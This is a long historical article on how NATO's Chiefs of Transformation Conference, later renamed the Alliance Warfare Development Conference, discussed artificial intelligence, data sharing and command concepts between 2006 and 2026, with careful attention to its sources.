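# NATO's Chiefs of Transformation Conference and artificial intelligence, 2006 to 2026

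## How the conference began and first took up AI, 2006 to 2016

The Chiefs of Transformation Conference is a yearly meeting of the officers and officials who lead military modernisation in NATO. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, has hosted it since 2006 and renamed it the Alliance Warfare Development Conference in 2021. Artificial intelligence (AI) first appears in the record of its discussions in 2015, as one item in a list of commercial technologies. A year later, companies were demonstrating it to the delegates. Nearly everything public about the meetings comes from ACT or people it invited, so claims about the conference's influence need some care.

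### ACT and the chiefs of transformation

In 2003 NATO reorganized its military structure around two strategic commands. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported at the time that Allied Command Operations in Mons, Belgium, would conduct operations, while Allied Command Transformation (ACT) would promote and oversee the continuing transformation of the members' forces. NATO (2004) explained "transformation" as making sure that the alliance's forces have the right structure for a new security environment. In practice, ACT's work ranges from forecasting and new concepts to experiments, training and planning for equipment. The general or admiral who heads ACT, called the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT), hosts the conference.

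The forces that ACT is supposed to transform belong to NATO's members. *Commander Describes NATO Transformation Efforts* (Lyle, 2012) reports that General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the French officer who was then SACT, told reporters at the 2012 conference that the countries were the stakeholders because they supply the people and the budget. Each country has its own chief of transformation, the senior officer or official in charge of modernising its forces. If these chiefs plan separately, their armies may arrive at the same operation with equipment that does not work together.

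According to ACT, the nations asked for the conference. The first one ended on 13 September 2006, and leaders from 25 of the 26 members attended. NATO (2006) reported that they came to align the goals of the alliance and individual countries and to compare lessons and best practices. The themes were interoperability (the ability of different nations' forces and systems to work together), future capabilities, defence planning, training and testing new concepts. The tangible result was a website where countries could post contacts, list their areas of focus and share information. The later meetings on record were all held in December.

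The conference draws generals, admirals and senior civilians from the member states, along with NATO staff, companies, academics and officers from partner nations, which cooperate with NATO without belonging to it. In *Training, Resource Sharing Boost Transformation Initiatives*, Lyle (2012) counted 28 members and 17 partners. The programme consists of plenaries, which are speeches and panels before the whole audience, and syndicates, which are smaller groups with one topic each.

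*2019 Chiefs of Transformation Conference* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2019) gives the clearest description of how a syndicate works. An ACT general or admiral leads the group, with support from nations, industry and academia. The organisers set out a premise, an aim and a list of questions. One question in 2019 was how each nation deals with the interoperability problems that AI and other disruptive technologies create. The participants answer from national experience, then draw up main points and "actionable items" and present them on slides at the closing plenary. General André Lanata, SACT in 2019, said in closing remarks published by NATO Allied Command Transformation (2020) that a new format from 2017 onwards allowed more discussion and debate than the meetings up to 2016.

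### From an idea in Norfolk to a national target

The conference's actionable items are not binding. NATO's senior military body is the Military Committee, where the members' chiefs of defence, their highest-ranking officers, meet several times a year. Their discussions, as NATO (2005) explained, form the basis of the military advice that goes to the alliance's civilian decision-making bodies. The highest is the North Atlantic Council, in which the governments decide. The conference is outside this chain and can only contribute to its discussions. In CHIPS's *NATO's Chiefs of Transformation Conference* (2016), a release in a US Navy technology magazine, ACT's press office claimed only that the conference "informs deliberations" of the Council, of ministers and of the Military Committee. The release gave no example of a decision that the conference had changed, so even this advisory influence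 rests on the word of ACT, the host.

An idea has real influence only if it enters the NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP), the four-year cycle in which the alliance decides what forces it needs and asks each member for a share of them. If a syndicate agreed, for example, that large headquarters need software to sort intelligence from several countries' sensors, the proposal would have to pass five steps, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2023 Report* (2023) sets out.

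1. *Establish political guidance.* The governments agree on the overall aims and the level of ambition, meaning how many operations, and of what kind, NATO should be able to handle. Better intelligence software would have to serve one of those aims.
2. *Determine requirements.* Military planners turn the guidance into the Minimum Capability Requirements, the complete set of capabilities needed to meet it. SACT is responsible for delivering this document, so an idea that has convinced ACT's staff has its best chance here.
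3. *Apportion requirements and set targets.* NATO divides the list among the members. ACT leads only the initial part of this step, by NATO Allied Command Transformation's own description, and the governments have to agree on the result. One member might now receive a target to provide the software, or a headquarters that uses it.
4. *Facilitate implementation.* The member buys, builds or trains what it has promised, and NATO helps. This work goes on throughout the cycle.
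5. *Review results.* NATO checks how each member is doing, twice in every cycle according to NATO, and the findings inform the next round of targets.

The process is slow. In the most recent cycle, governments agreed on the guidance in February 2023 and, according to NATO, ministers agreed on the resulting targets in June 2025, so members waited more than two years for new targets. The targets are also not orders. ACT's 2023 report describes the NDPP as a tool to "influence" the Allies, who own the process and keep political control of it throughout. That influence may still be large. Lapsley and Vandier (2025), in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, argue that the latest targets will shape national defence policies for two decades, although both were senior NATO officials writing about their own process.

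### The years before AI

No known record shows AI or autonomous systems as a topic at the conferences before 2015. The 2006 themes did not include them. In 2012 Paloméros spoke about joint training and Smart Defence, a set of 24 multinational projects through which members shared costs. NATO Allied Command Transformation's announcement, *Chiefs of Transformation Conference & Round Table / Partner Round Table 2012* (2012), credits the chiefs of transformation with launching ten new initiatives but does not identify them.

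By 2014 the alliance was worried about technology. Paloméros (2014), in *SACT Remarks to COTC Panel 1*, asked whether NATO could keep its military lead, and cited studies and US officials suggesting that the West might lose it within about 15 years. These estimates were part of the case for the "third offset", an American strategy for renewing that lead. But the two "game changers" he identified were the spread of missiles and air defences that could keep NATO forces out of a region, and hybrid strategy, the mixing of conventional and unconventional means that he saw in Ukraine. He discussed drones mainly as something armed groups might acquire, and did not mention AI.

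The lack of any public mention of AI is weaker evidence than it seems that the early conferences didn't discuss it. The earliest conference speech in ACT's public list of its commanders' speeches is the December 2014 speech, and hardly any public account exists of several earlier meetings. Participants may well have raised machine learning at one of those meetings without it being publicly recorded.

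### 2015: expertise from outside the defence industry

The 2015 conference had the theme "Strategic Innovation and Sustained Transformation". Over 250 military and civilian leaders attended, nearly 100 of them from partner nations, according to the NCI Agency, which runs NATO's communications and information systems (*NATO and Partners Gather to Discuss Strategic Innovation and Sustained Transformation*, 2016). Much of the discussion concerned the NATO summit in Warsaw the following July.

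The new SACT, the French air force general Denis Mercier, wanted the audience to look at least 15 years ahead. Mercier (2015), in *SACT's Remarks to COTC Panel 1*, expected weapons to act with more autonomy, the flow of unstructured data to keep growing, and the time for decisions to shrink as missiles became faster. He concluded that command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces) mattered most for transforming NATO's military capacity. A future command and control system would have to handle large amounts of data and connect the members' own systems, and it would "undoubtedly" be a cloud architecture, in which computing is shared over a network. To build it, NATO would have to work more closely with companies that understood complex architectures, big data or artificial intelligence.

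That was the speech's only reference to AI, and it described expertise that NATO lacked without mentioning a particular military use. Mercier made the same point to journalism students at a press conference. *NATO Chief's Rapid Response in Norfolk Conference* (Khoo, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reported that he wanted specialists in cloud management, big data, AI and 3D printing from outside the traditional defence industry, and that ACT planned events over the next two years to attract them.

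The NCI Agency's list of the conference's main conclusions did not include the idea. The list covered connecting the members' networks, securing interoperability, deciding faster, and setting priorities among multinational projects. The proposal also came at a poor time for defence planning. Paloméros had said a year earlier that the political guidance for the next NDPP cycle was due by June 2015, so a proposal made at the December 2015 conference missed this first step by six months. It could still be included in the requirements, but on a four-year cycle the next guidance would not come until about 2019.

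### 2016: companies, six areas and a forecast

The conference of 13 to 15 December 2016 was about twice as large, with over 500 participants from some 50 countries. Its theme was "Innovate, Adapt, and Transform NATO for 2030 and beyond", which is also the title of the fullest account (Anderson, 2016). Anderson, an editor at the US Navy magazine that also carried ACT's release, counted fifteen companies, including IBM, Amazon, Airbus and Thales, that demonstrated cloud computing, AI, big data analytics and autonomous systems. Mercier's figure in his opening speech comes to sixteen. ACT wanted the companies' business methods as well as their products. Mercier asked how they kept up their daily business while investing heavily in the future, because NATO faced the same problem.

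Some of the AI on offer was mundane. In interviews collected in Defense & Aerospace Report's *2016 Chiefs of Transformation Conference*, the head of a small research company presented a program that answered questions about the US Air Force's contracting rules, and a manager from another firm, Sentrana, talked about applying AI to complex problems without hiring data scientists. PlanetRisk offered more sensitive software, which used openly available data for prediction and analysis, including tracking individuals worldwide.

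Mercier organised his opening speech around six areas for improving NATO's military capacity over the long term. He had named the same six in 2015, with "manpower" instead of "human capital". In *NATO's Strategic Military Intent* (Mercier, 2016), he asked for the following in each area.

| Area | What Mercier wanted in the longer term |
|---|---|
| Command and control | A broad network that draws on better sensors, faster data processing and AI |
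| Logistics and sustainability | Shared responsibility among the members; spare parts from 3D printers and delivery by drone |
| Capability development | New technologies, worked out with industry, for equipment that takes 10 to 15 years to develop |
| Partnerships | A broader network of partners, once NATO has streamlined its overlapping initiatives |
| Training and exercises | Field exercises in combination with simulation over networks |
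| Human capital | Leaders and operators with the skills to use AI and autonomous systems |

Mercier raised AI under two topics. Under command and control, he described a model that could combine publicly available information with traditional intelligence expertise. He thought that the new network might allow more decentralised control of forces, and that military leaders would have to change their way of thinking to accept it. Under human capital, where AI had not come up the year before, he asked what skills future leaders and operators would need, and said that NATO must consider "the human factor and role" when it built AI or autonomous systems into its operations. He did not say what that role should be, or which decisions a machine should never make.

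The speech also shows how much work had to come before AI. Mercier described an exercise the previous week in which American paratroopers flew nonstop from North Carolina and jumped into Germany. He asked whether they would have been able to set up secure communications with other NATO troops on the ground or coordinate fire support. His remedy was Federated Mission Networking, a common standard for connecting members' command systems that grew out of the network NATO had built in Afghanistan. ACT was introducing the standard in stages, starting with simple functions, and Mercier named the systems ACT would look at in 2017. He gave no stages, date or budget for AI, which remained an aspiration. This order was sensible, because a program that fuses intelligence from many countries is of little use while their systems cannot exchange it.

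The conference dealt most directly with the military use of such machines in a panel called "Enhanced Decision Making through Advanced Computing", where industry representatives showed computing and analytical tools for commanders. According to a forecast in the conference documents, reported by Anderson, computers using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) would in the long term give front-line commanders timely and accurate judgments based on data. They would complement existing methods and allow better-informed decisions closer to the fighting.

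This forecast came from a session in which companies were presenting their own technology. It gave no date for "long term", and Anderson's account contains no test results to support the word "accurate". Accuracy is the hardest part of the promise to keep against an enemy who is trying to deceive. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference* suggests that by December 2025 the members had moved from asking what new technology might one day do for commanders to asking how quickly NATO could get it into use.

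## Data sharing and decision-making at the conferences of 2017 to 2019

The software that companies demonstrated in 2016 needs large amounts of data, and much of the alliance's military data belongs to its members. Most of the discussion of AI at the next three conferences was about this problem. The participants wanted NATO to use AI to help commanders make decisions, but in 2018 they concluded that the members would first have to be willing to share their data.

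### 2017: a recommendation to use AI

In December 2017 Mercier dropped the panels and built the whole conference around five syndicates, each led by a national chief of transformation. He wanted them to define problems before proposing solutions. His example in *SACT opening address at Chiefs Of Transformation Conference 2017* (Mercier, 2017) was the replacement of NATO's AWACS, the radar aircraft that watch the alliance's airspace, by about 2035. ACT had first asked what surveillance and control would have to do in 2035, rather than starting with another aircraft and a better radar, and concluded that NATO needed digital systems to collect, combine and redistribute data. NATO still had to find the right "human versus machine balance" in this work, and ACT had started an Autonomy Programme to identify military principles for autonomous systems.

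One syndicate discussed decision-making. *Characteristics of the future* (Glaspie, 2017), a student newspaper article, reported that officers and civilians there talked about old ways of thinking, education, using technology and learning to do without it. Jay Paxton, an ACT communications official, argued that commanders should involve subordinates in decisions because young people relied on technology more than their superiors did. The article does not mention AI.

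The source for the 2017 conference's conclusion about AI is a speech given a year later by General André Lanata, who had succeeded Mercier as SACT. In *SACT's Closing Remarks at The COTC 2018*, Lanata (2018) recalled that participants had wanted NATO to bring autonomous systems, advanced analytics, AI and decision support tools into its processes. As he reported it, the recommendation did not specify which processes, who should do the work or by when.

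### 2018: the case for sharing data

More than 500 people from 28 members and 22 partner nations attended the conference on 12 and 13 December 2018, whose theme was "Disruptive Advances Shaping Warfare". One of its four syndicates dealt with data in command and control. Lanata summed up the discussion by saying that NATO had to become better at collecting and labelling data and making it available for experiments and analysis, so that it could use AI "intelligently". He called this "less a technological challenge than a political will to share Data". NATO could provide the systems, but it also needed a policy that treated data as a strategic resource.

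In a speech that May, Mercier had described what members might gain from sharing data. In his example, a soldier under fire calls for support. At present the request goes to an operations centre, which orders artillery fire or an air strike. In the digital version described in *NATO Science and Technology Organisation conference Bordeaux* (Mercier, 2018), the system would locate the soldier and find the vehicles, aircraft, drones and ships nearby. These would exchange data to validate the target and then offer options with different levels of risk. A human would still decide, "if this is our choice", and the rules of engagement would determine which steps to automate. The idea only works if a drone from one country can pass its data to a gun from another.

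Suppose the 29 members wanted such a system to use one AI model, a program that learns patterns from examples, to recognise enemy vehicles in drone footage. They would have to do four things.

1. *Collect the footage.* Each country has to keep its recordings and note where, when and with which camera it made them. A model cannot learn from footage that a unit deletes after a mission.
2. *Label it.* People mark which images show a tank, a truck or an ambulance, and training adjusts the model until its answers match these labels. Some methods find patterns without labels, but NATO would still need labelled images to measure how often the model is right. The labels also have to mean the same thing everywhere. If one country's "tank" includes vehicles that another calls "armoured carrier", the model learns contradictory answers.
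3. *Use common formats.* The files have to record position, time and type of sensor in the same way. Otherwise the software cannot combine them, or it combines them wrongly and puts a vehicle in the wrong place.
4. *Get permission.* A country may refuse to share because its footage reveals where its drones fly or how well their cameras see. If the northern members refuse, the model may never learn what a tank looks like in snow. Countries could train a model on their own premises and share only the result, but this also needs their consent, since a trained model can reveal something about its data. They have to agree again when the model is in use and needs live footage.

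NATO can help with the first three steps by paying for systems and setting standards, but only the governments can give permission, which supports Lanata's view. Defense & Aerospace Report's interview *NATO's Sharpy on Alliance Capability Development, Exercises, Wargaming* (2018) also supports it. Lieutenant General Tom Sharpy, ACT's head of capability development, said of Trident Juncture, a large exercise that autumn, that for the first time in an exercise NATO had shared all the data it had used and was now analysing it. Sharing was evidently possible once the participants wanted it, although exercise data is less sensitive than real intelligence.

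But Lanata probably underrated the technical side. *Using data analytics and machine learning to assess NATO's information environment*, a paper for NATO's science organisation, treats data literacy and the readiness of NATO's data as a key gap. In December 2025 a senior NATO official still complained that data on air threats was held in incompatible systems, as Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) reported. The two problems are hard to separate, because governments also create the incompatibility by buying their systems independently.

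The policy that the syndicate wanted came almost three years later. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, defence ministers endorsed a Data Exploitation Framework Policy in October 2021. NATO's account does not connect the policy with the conference.

### What became of the 2017 recommendation

In 2018 Lanata cited the Emerging and Disruptive Technology (EDT) Roadmap as an example of how ACT was acting on the previous year's recommendation, calling it "a very concrete step in that direction". EDT is NATO's label for a group of new technologies that includes AI, autonomy and quantum computing. Sharpy dated the roadmap to June 2018 and said the alliance had set its three priorities: better decision-making, better capability development, and preparation of the area that NATO's commander in Europe has to defend. In December 2019 NATO's leaders agreed a separate EDT Implementation Roadmap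 covering seven technology areas, including data, AI and autonomy.

Lanata also named two projects that used data to support strategic decisions. He did not explain the first, NATO Shared Strategic Awareness, but Mercier's speech in May indicates its likely aim. Mercier wanted tools that would connect weak signals from many sources and warn of a crisis early. He compared this to the case of an aircraft manufacturer that could not explain a recurring engine problem until an analysis of data from the entire plane traced it to a sensor in the tail. Nobody had suspected the sensor because its readings stayed within the accepted margins. Mercier also cautioned that Google had tried to predict flu outbreaks from data in 2008 and failed.

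No known public account describes a finished system called NATO Shared Strategic Awareness. In October 2019 ACT was only "beginning to experiment" with tools to assist decisions, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Assisted Decision Making* (2019). The closest later project is Political-Military Assisted Decision Making, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as still under development. The software is meant to process reports from command systems and open sources around the clock, compare them with a structured model of NATO's interests, and pick out small signs of danger. This closely resembles what Mercier wanted, but ACT does not present the two as the same project.

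The second project, Information Environment Assessment (IEA), is much better documented. It examines what NATO, its adversaries and everyone else communicate in public, and how audiences react. It is meant to identify disinformation, find early signs of hostile action and measure whether NATO's own messages work.

ACT tried out the method during Trident Juncture. One of NATO's regional headquarters set up a "fusion cell" in Oslo from 25 October to 7 November (NATO, 2018). Analysts in several places monitored different channels with various software. A second group compared their findings with NATO's communication goals and wrote reports for the commanders. NATO mentioned data analytics but described no role for AI in the cell, and people made the judgments. Lanata called the result "very promising", and the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, reported better public engagement.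 Both had taken part in the work they were judging, Dstl by helping to assess NATO's communications during the exercise.

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) declared an initial version of Information Environment Assessment (IEA) ready in June 2019 and planned the full version for 2022. The initial version depended on in-house methods and a very small staff. The full version missed its date. According to ACT's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023), the programme plan was still waiting for approval by the North Atlantic Council in April 2023, ACT was testing a prototype called Merlin, and the programme needed 48 new civilian posts because few members had soldiers who could do the analysis. IEA was by then part of NATO's official doctrine, *AJP-10.1 Information Operations* (2023), although it still lacked the people and software to be carried out fully.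 Two years later ACT still described it as a project, with AI to process the data and predict trends.

The conference almost certainly did not start IEA. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2020 Fact Sheet* (2020), NATO's International Military Staff, which supports the Military Committee, ordered it. The final report on the first experiment dates from February 2018, two months after the 2017 conference, so the work had very probably begun before it.

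The conference could have had some influence on the roadmap, which followed it by six months. But ACT was promoting the same ideas elsewhere. In March 2018 Mercier told the North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee, which had far more power than the conference to set NATO's priorities, that disruptive technologies could change the nature of warfare (Mercier, 2018, *SACT's opening remarks to the NAC/MC Away Day*). Lanata claimed only that the roadmap and the projects went in the direction the conference had recommended, not that the conference had caused them.

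### Young Disruptors, partners and companies

The clearest effect of the 2017 conference was the Young Disruptors' Forum, which ACT added in 2018 because, Sharpy said, a few young local participants had brought a different perspective the year before. Most countries sent a young professional to the forum. Lanata reported that these participants and local students saw three main problems: too little transparency and information sharing among nations, slow decisions, and a culture that does not accept failure.

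Their superiors already agreed on the third point. Sharpy had shown a video in which Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, argued that an experiment expected to succeed is only a demonstration. Lanata told the nations to commit people and money to experiments and "accept to fail". A year later, in 2019, the syndicate on innovation again counted fear of failure among the largest hurdles.

Decisions were slow partly because of how NATO approved spending. Sharpy said that a jointly funded project had sometimes needed up to 15 approvals for its equipment alone, and that NATO was reducing these to four. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *NATO's Grand on Accelerating Alliance Acquisition Programs* (2018), Camille Grand, the NATO official responsible for defence investment, said that the allies had given up some control over details but would keep control of their money. The reform appears to have had limits.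 In 2023, the IEA plan was waiting for the second gate of the governance model for jointly funded projects, nearly four years after its initial version.

Most members of the partner nations' syndicate were wary of adopting disruptive technologies and preferred more practical solutions. The group thought that existing technology could solve some of the problems with sharing information, but that NATO would pay for it only if someone clearly demonstrated its value to the alliance. Lanata's summary does not give the partners' reasons. The syndicate on long-term planning was also cautious and thought that NATO should put its people first and not rely exclusively on technology. The Young Disruptors, by contrast, wanted NATO to move faster. They were not entirely independent critics, because their own chiefs of transformation had brought them, as ACT's chief of staff, Vice Admiral Paul Bennett,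 explained in Defense & Aerospace Report's *NATO's Bennett on Driving Innovation, Capability Development* (2018).

Companies were more closely involved in the conference than most of its critics were. In 2018 the senior delegates spent part of the programme at a Lockheed Martin innovation centre. Lanata (2018), in *SACT's Opening Remarks at The COTC 2018*, also welcomed Dataiku, which makes software for data analysis and machine learning and had won a competition run by ACT's Innovation Hub in Paris that April. Alsop (2020), in *Helping NATO to develop and deploy AI in the field*, reported that by February 2020 Dataiku was working with ACT as one of its central platforms for building and deploying AI. This result is more tangible than most of the syndicates' recommendations, but Dataiku had won the competition eight months before it appeared at the conference.

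### 2019: four syndicates and their requests

The conference of 10 to 12 December 2019 had four syndicates. The official report from NATO Allied Command Transformation lists their conclusions in unusual detail.

| Syndicate | Main findings | Main action items |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Nations fear failure and do not like to share their problems | ACT should help nations build their own innovation centres; NATO should share more data with partners |
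| Interoperability | NATO is not ready for future problems and makes too little use of lessons from exercises | Develop common standards faster and enforce them; agree on a common framework |
| Resilience against terrorism and hybrid attacks | Nations do not share priority information effectively or agree on how to respond to it | Build a simulated information environment that detects unusual patterns; link information centres across regions |
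| Human capital and decision-making | Leaders need training before NATO adds technology to decisions; barriers to sharing could limit that technology | Create a leadership programme; speed up technology for collecting and processing data |

The innovation group discussed the NATO Innovation Network, through which ACT's Innovation Hub wanted to connect similar centres in the member states. Some nations already practised open innovation, others needed a little help, and the rest needed a lot. Some participants proposed that ACT collect everyone's needs on a single platform. This would require nations to admit their weaknesses, which the group called a hard step. No known public account describes how the network fared.

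Although ACT had asked the interoperability group how nations handle AI, neither the group's main points nor its action items mention it. The participants may still have discussed it, because the list is rough and repeats a request to engage strategic leaders. The question was important. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO C2COE, a NATO-affiliated centre for command and control, points out that nations will build AI differently and may use their systems side by side in one operation. A commander then has to know what each system does on its own and what it leaves to a person. The centre proposed a common standard for describing these human and machine roles.

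The resilience group's request for early detection amounts to a machine learning task, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. ACT later built a related tool for a NATO headquarters in the Netherlands. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *A new Resilience Data Analytics tool* (2022) describes the software, which uses open data and machine learning to estimate how resilient an area is. The tool covers the seven requirements for civil preparedness that the group had also discussed, although ACT does not trace it to the conference.

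The human capital group came closest to the subject of the 2017 recommendation. Its participants thought that educating leaders was "critical before integrating technologies into the decision making cycle", partly because training would help them to trust the data. But they also asked NATO to introduce technology faster. NATO could do both only if training kept pace, and the group set no schedule for either. Its emphasis on trust was also incomplete, because a commander needs to know when to distrust a model. Mercier had asked for more in 2018, when he wanted people who could understand and explain the recommendations of complex algorithms.

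The Young Disruptors joined all four groups that year. The Joint Force Training Centre (2019), a NATO school that sent a delegation, put their number at 15. One of them, the 21-year-old student Nicole Davis, found senior leaders mostly open to her views but doubted that the alliance could react fast enough when a single tweet might change world politics. The group again asked for more data sharing and suggested that NATO decide which data really needed protection and which it could release.

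## A new name and a focus on multi-domain operations, 2020 to 2023

The pandemic moved the next conference online. On 3 December 2020 the chiefs of transformation met for one day instead of the usual three. They discussed one document in detail, the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept (NWCC). Over the next three years this concept shaped much of the conference's agenda and probably its new name. AI became one part of a larger plan for how NATO should command its forces.

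### The capstone concept and the change of name

The NWCC is about where NATO should be in 2040. A second concept, on deterrence and defence in the Euro-Atlantic area, covers the near future. Both carry out the military strategy of 2019, which NATO Allied Command Transformation calls the first document of its kind in over 50 years. ACT expected the alliance's military advantage to erode unless NATO changed how it thinks, organises and acts. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *The NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept* groups the necessary work under five "warfare development imperatives":

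- *Cognitive superiority* means understanding the surroundings and possible adversaries in relation to NATO's own capabilities and aims.
- *Layered resilience* is the ability to absorb shocks and fight on, which depends on civilian services as well as armies.
- *Influence and power projection* means shaping events in NATO's favour, for example by forcing an adversary to choose between bad options.
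- *Cross-domain command* should let commanders understand what is happening on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and act on it quickly.
- *Integrated multi-domain defence* protects the alliance's ability to decide and act against a threat from any of these directions.

ACT's summary of the concept does not mention AI, although the first and fourth imperatives require NATO to process more information than its staff can read. *Ensuring Stability in North America and the Euro-Atlantic Region* (Molmer, Barker and colleagues, 2022) notes that the NWCC also recommends technologies for mastering big data and advanced analytics.

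The conference came too late to have had much influence on the concept. Molmer and his co-authors, four American officers, one of whom worked at ACT, trace the idea to General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking US officer, who took it to the Military Committee. By December 2020 ACT had spent over 18 months on the text and was preparing it for approval, which followed in 2021. ACT consulted widely while working on the text and may have included some of the conference's delegates.

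The meeting of 7 to 9 December 2021 was the first under the name Alliance Warfare Development Conference. ACT gives no reason for the change in its public account, but the meeting's theme, "The Alliance Warfare Development Agenda: From Concept to Implementation", suggests one. The agenda is the plan for carrying out the NWCC, and the conference became the yearly meeting about that plan. The agenda began with ten "lines of delivery", some of which NATO does not expect to complete until 2040. Molmer and colleagues warned that the plan lacked staff. New permanent posts need the North Atlantic Council's approval, which could take more than five years, so a country that volunteered to lead a line would have to send its own people or rely on contractors.

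General Philippe Lavigne of the French air force, who had succeeded Lanata as SACT in September 2021, hosted that year's conference. No known public source records what he told the delegates then or at the next conference, held from 6 to 8 December 2022. ACT's conference page gives no formal theme for 2022, only the general subject of the future of warfare development in a dangerous new security environment.

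The best guide to what ACT wanted from the 2022 meeting is an article it published beforehand in International Policy Digest. ACT recalled that almost every observer had expected Ukraine's defence to collapse within days of the Russian invasion, and concluded that "we do not predict the future very well". It argued that armies should therefore learn to adapt quickly. It said the usual method of setting requirements from the top and then signing contracts was obsolete, at least for digital equipment, and it wanted the defence industry to work less like a carmaker and more like an app developer.

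This argument is hard to reconcile with a concept that describes the battlefield of 2040. ACT could reply that the NWCC sets a direction and leaves the details open. But a plan whose lines of delivery run for almost 20 years depends on some forecast being roughly right. Molmer and his co-authors wanted ACT to set up a "red team" to keep challenging its assumptions.

### Multi-domain operations and the place of AI in them

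Most of the conference's agenda came to support multi-domain operations (MDO). In MDO, NATO coordinates its military activity across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace and aligns it with the work of civilian bodies, so that the effects reinforce each other. Armies, navies and air forces already cooperate in joint operations. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, MDO differs mainly by also including non-military actors such as ministries and companies. NATO's members approved the concept on 19 May 2023.

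In ACT's own example, NATO has to quickly hit a target that threatens NATO troops or civilians. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck that will drive away in twenty minutes. A drone has detected something on a road, but the commander needs a positive identification before acting. A commercial satellite company sends images of the area almost as soon as it takes them. Intelligence staff confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and track it, and the commander chooses the force in the best position to attack, which may be an aircraft, a ship or rocket artillery. The company stays connected in case NATO needs more images.

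ACT's version of the example does not mention AI. The Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence (2026), a NATO-affiliated centre, adds it in a factsheet, where "AI-enabled tools" bring the satellite data into the system that supports the commander. Such software might search the images for vehicles shaped like a launcher, match one to the drone's report and show which units are within range. This would leave the staff more of the twenty minutes to decide.

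NATO officials expected AI to do more than sort images. Background papers in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Multi-Domain Operation Conference 2023*, the record of a separate meeting in Copenhagen that October, suggest that it could make data analysis faster and more accurate and assist decisions through autonomous functions. General Chris Badia, ACT's deputy commander, hoped it would help connect older equipment. He said in DefenseScoop's *AI capabilities ‘of highest importance’ for NATO transformation efforts* (2022) that the F-35 fighter already shares data through a combat cloud, but that he was more concerned about F-16s and other older jets. The article does not explain how AI would connect them. An old aircraft would first need a suitable radio and a common data format, which AI cannot replace.

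The satellite company is a weak point in the example, because NATO cannot give it orders. The Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence points out that the alliance has to make agreements with such companies long before a crisis. Ann Dailey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, discussed the risk in a paper for the Copenhagen meeting. She wrote that Ukraine had used the satellite internet service Starlink to command its forces, but that comments by Elon Musk, whose company runs it, showed the drawbacks of relying on a private supplier. She added that Ukraine could draw on safe supply routes and factories in NATO countries, but that NATO itself might not have these in a large war.

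NATO Allied Command Transformation nevertheless presents Ukraine as already conducting MDO, and cites its use of drones and Starlink. These examples are good evidence for the value of civilian technology in war, but they provide little evidence about AI because neither requires it. NATO's commanders still believe in MDO. In *NATO commanders see multi-domain operations as antidote to Russian way of war*, Adamowski (2026) quotes an American general who contrasts NATO with an army losing 30,000 soldiers a month in Ukraine.

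### The conference of 2023

The 2023 conference is the best documented of the four, although ACT's accounts of it disagree. The conference report gives the theme as "Shaping Today to Succeed Tomorrow" and the dates as 5 to 7 December. ACT's conference page gives "Acceleration of Transformation" and 6 to 7 December. NATO Space COE's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2023* (2023), a note from a NATO-affiliated centre whose director attended, confirms the later start. The report also counts "over 139 attendees" from "52 Allied and 11 Partner nations". The figure of 52 Allied nations cannot be right, since NATO had 31 members then and the report itself mentions 31 national defence plans. ACT may have been counting delegations.

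Even so, the conference had shrunk since 2018, when more than 500 people came. The 2023 delegates, 44 of them generals or admirals, all worked on warfare development for their countries, NATO's commands or NATO-affiliated centres. The report lists no companies or Young Disruptors, so the two groups that had pressed hardest for new technology in earlier years seem to have been absent.

Lavigne told the delegates that NATO had to transform quickly and substantially because world events were moving so fast, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Warfare Development Conference Concludes in Norfolk* (2023). Pål Jonson, Sweden's defence minister, gave the keynote on the second day, three months before his country joined the alliance. The report includes thanks for the speech but doesn't describe what he said.

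The four syndicates dealt with the future operating environment, Cross-Domain Command, the NATO Defence Planning Process and continuous experimentation. The first collected ideas for an ACT study of warfare over the next 20 years. Its participants thought that companies would know more about a battlefield than NATO did, as they already had in Ukraine, and asked whether the alliance could still fight without those companies. They also discussed Federated Mission Networking, the standard for connecting command systems that Mercier had promoted in 2016. Seven years later, they still considered it the right approach but found its introduction "too slow".

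The syndicate thought that AI, quantum computing and autonomous weapons would make operations faster, and that machines and crewed systems would make decisions at different speeds. Someone observed that the front in Ukraine "looks like Verdun in some ways", with large formations still fighting each other. The participants concluded that the speed of change varies, a more careful forecast than the one companies had presented in 2016.

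### A new approach to command

The second syndicate worked on the draft Cross-Domain Command Concept, which develops the fourth imperative of the NWCC. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2023), which appeared during the conference, states that current methods of command do not fully support planning, carrying out and assessing operations in all five domains. The draft attributed this problem to a lack of integration, agility and ability to survive attack.

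The proposed remedy mainly concerns people. The draft relies on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Teams from several domains would work together in this way. The commander's task would be "orchestration", meaning arranging activities in different domains to serve the same intention. ACT offered three candidate principles (share, empower, collaborate) and twelve broader considerations for command in 2040.

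In the draft's picture of that year, a common network would connect every level of command, from the strategic headquarters down, and front-line units would use a "5G-like" network. AI, tools for assisted decision-making, advanced analytics and autonomous systems would be part of the command networks and structures. In the launcher example, a brigade could then see the same identification as the headquarters and act on it without waiting for an order.

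The same network could also have the opposite effect, because a general who sees every vehicle on a screen, with an AI's recommendation beside it, may be tempted to direct each one personally. The draft relies on training and a change of culture to prevent this. ACT's preparatory paper quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that progress in command has often come less from superior technology than from recognising its limits and working around them.

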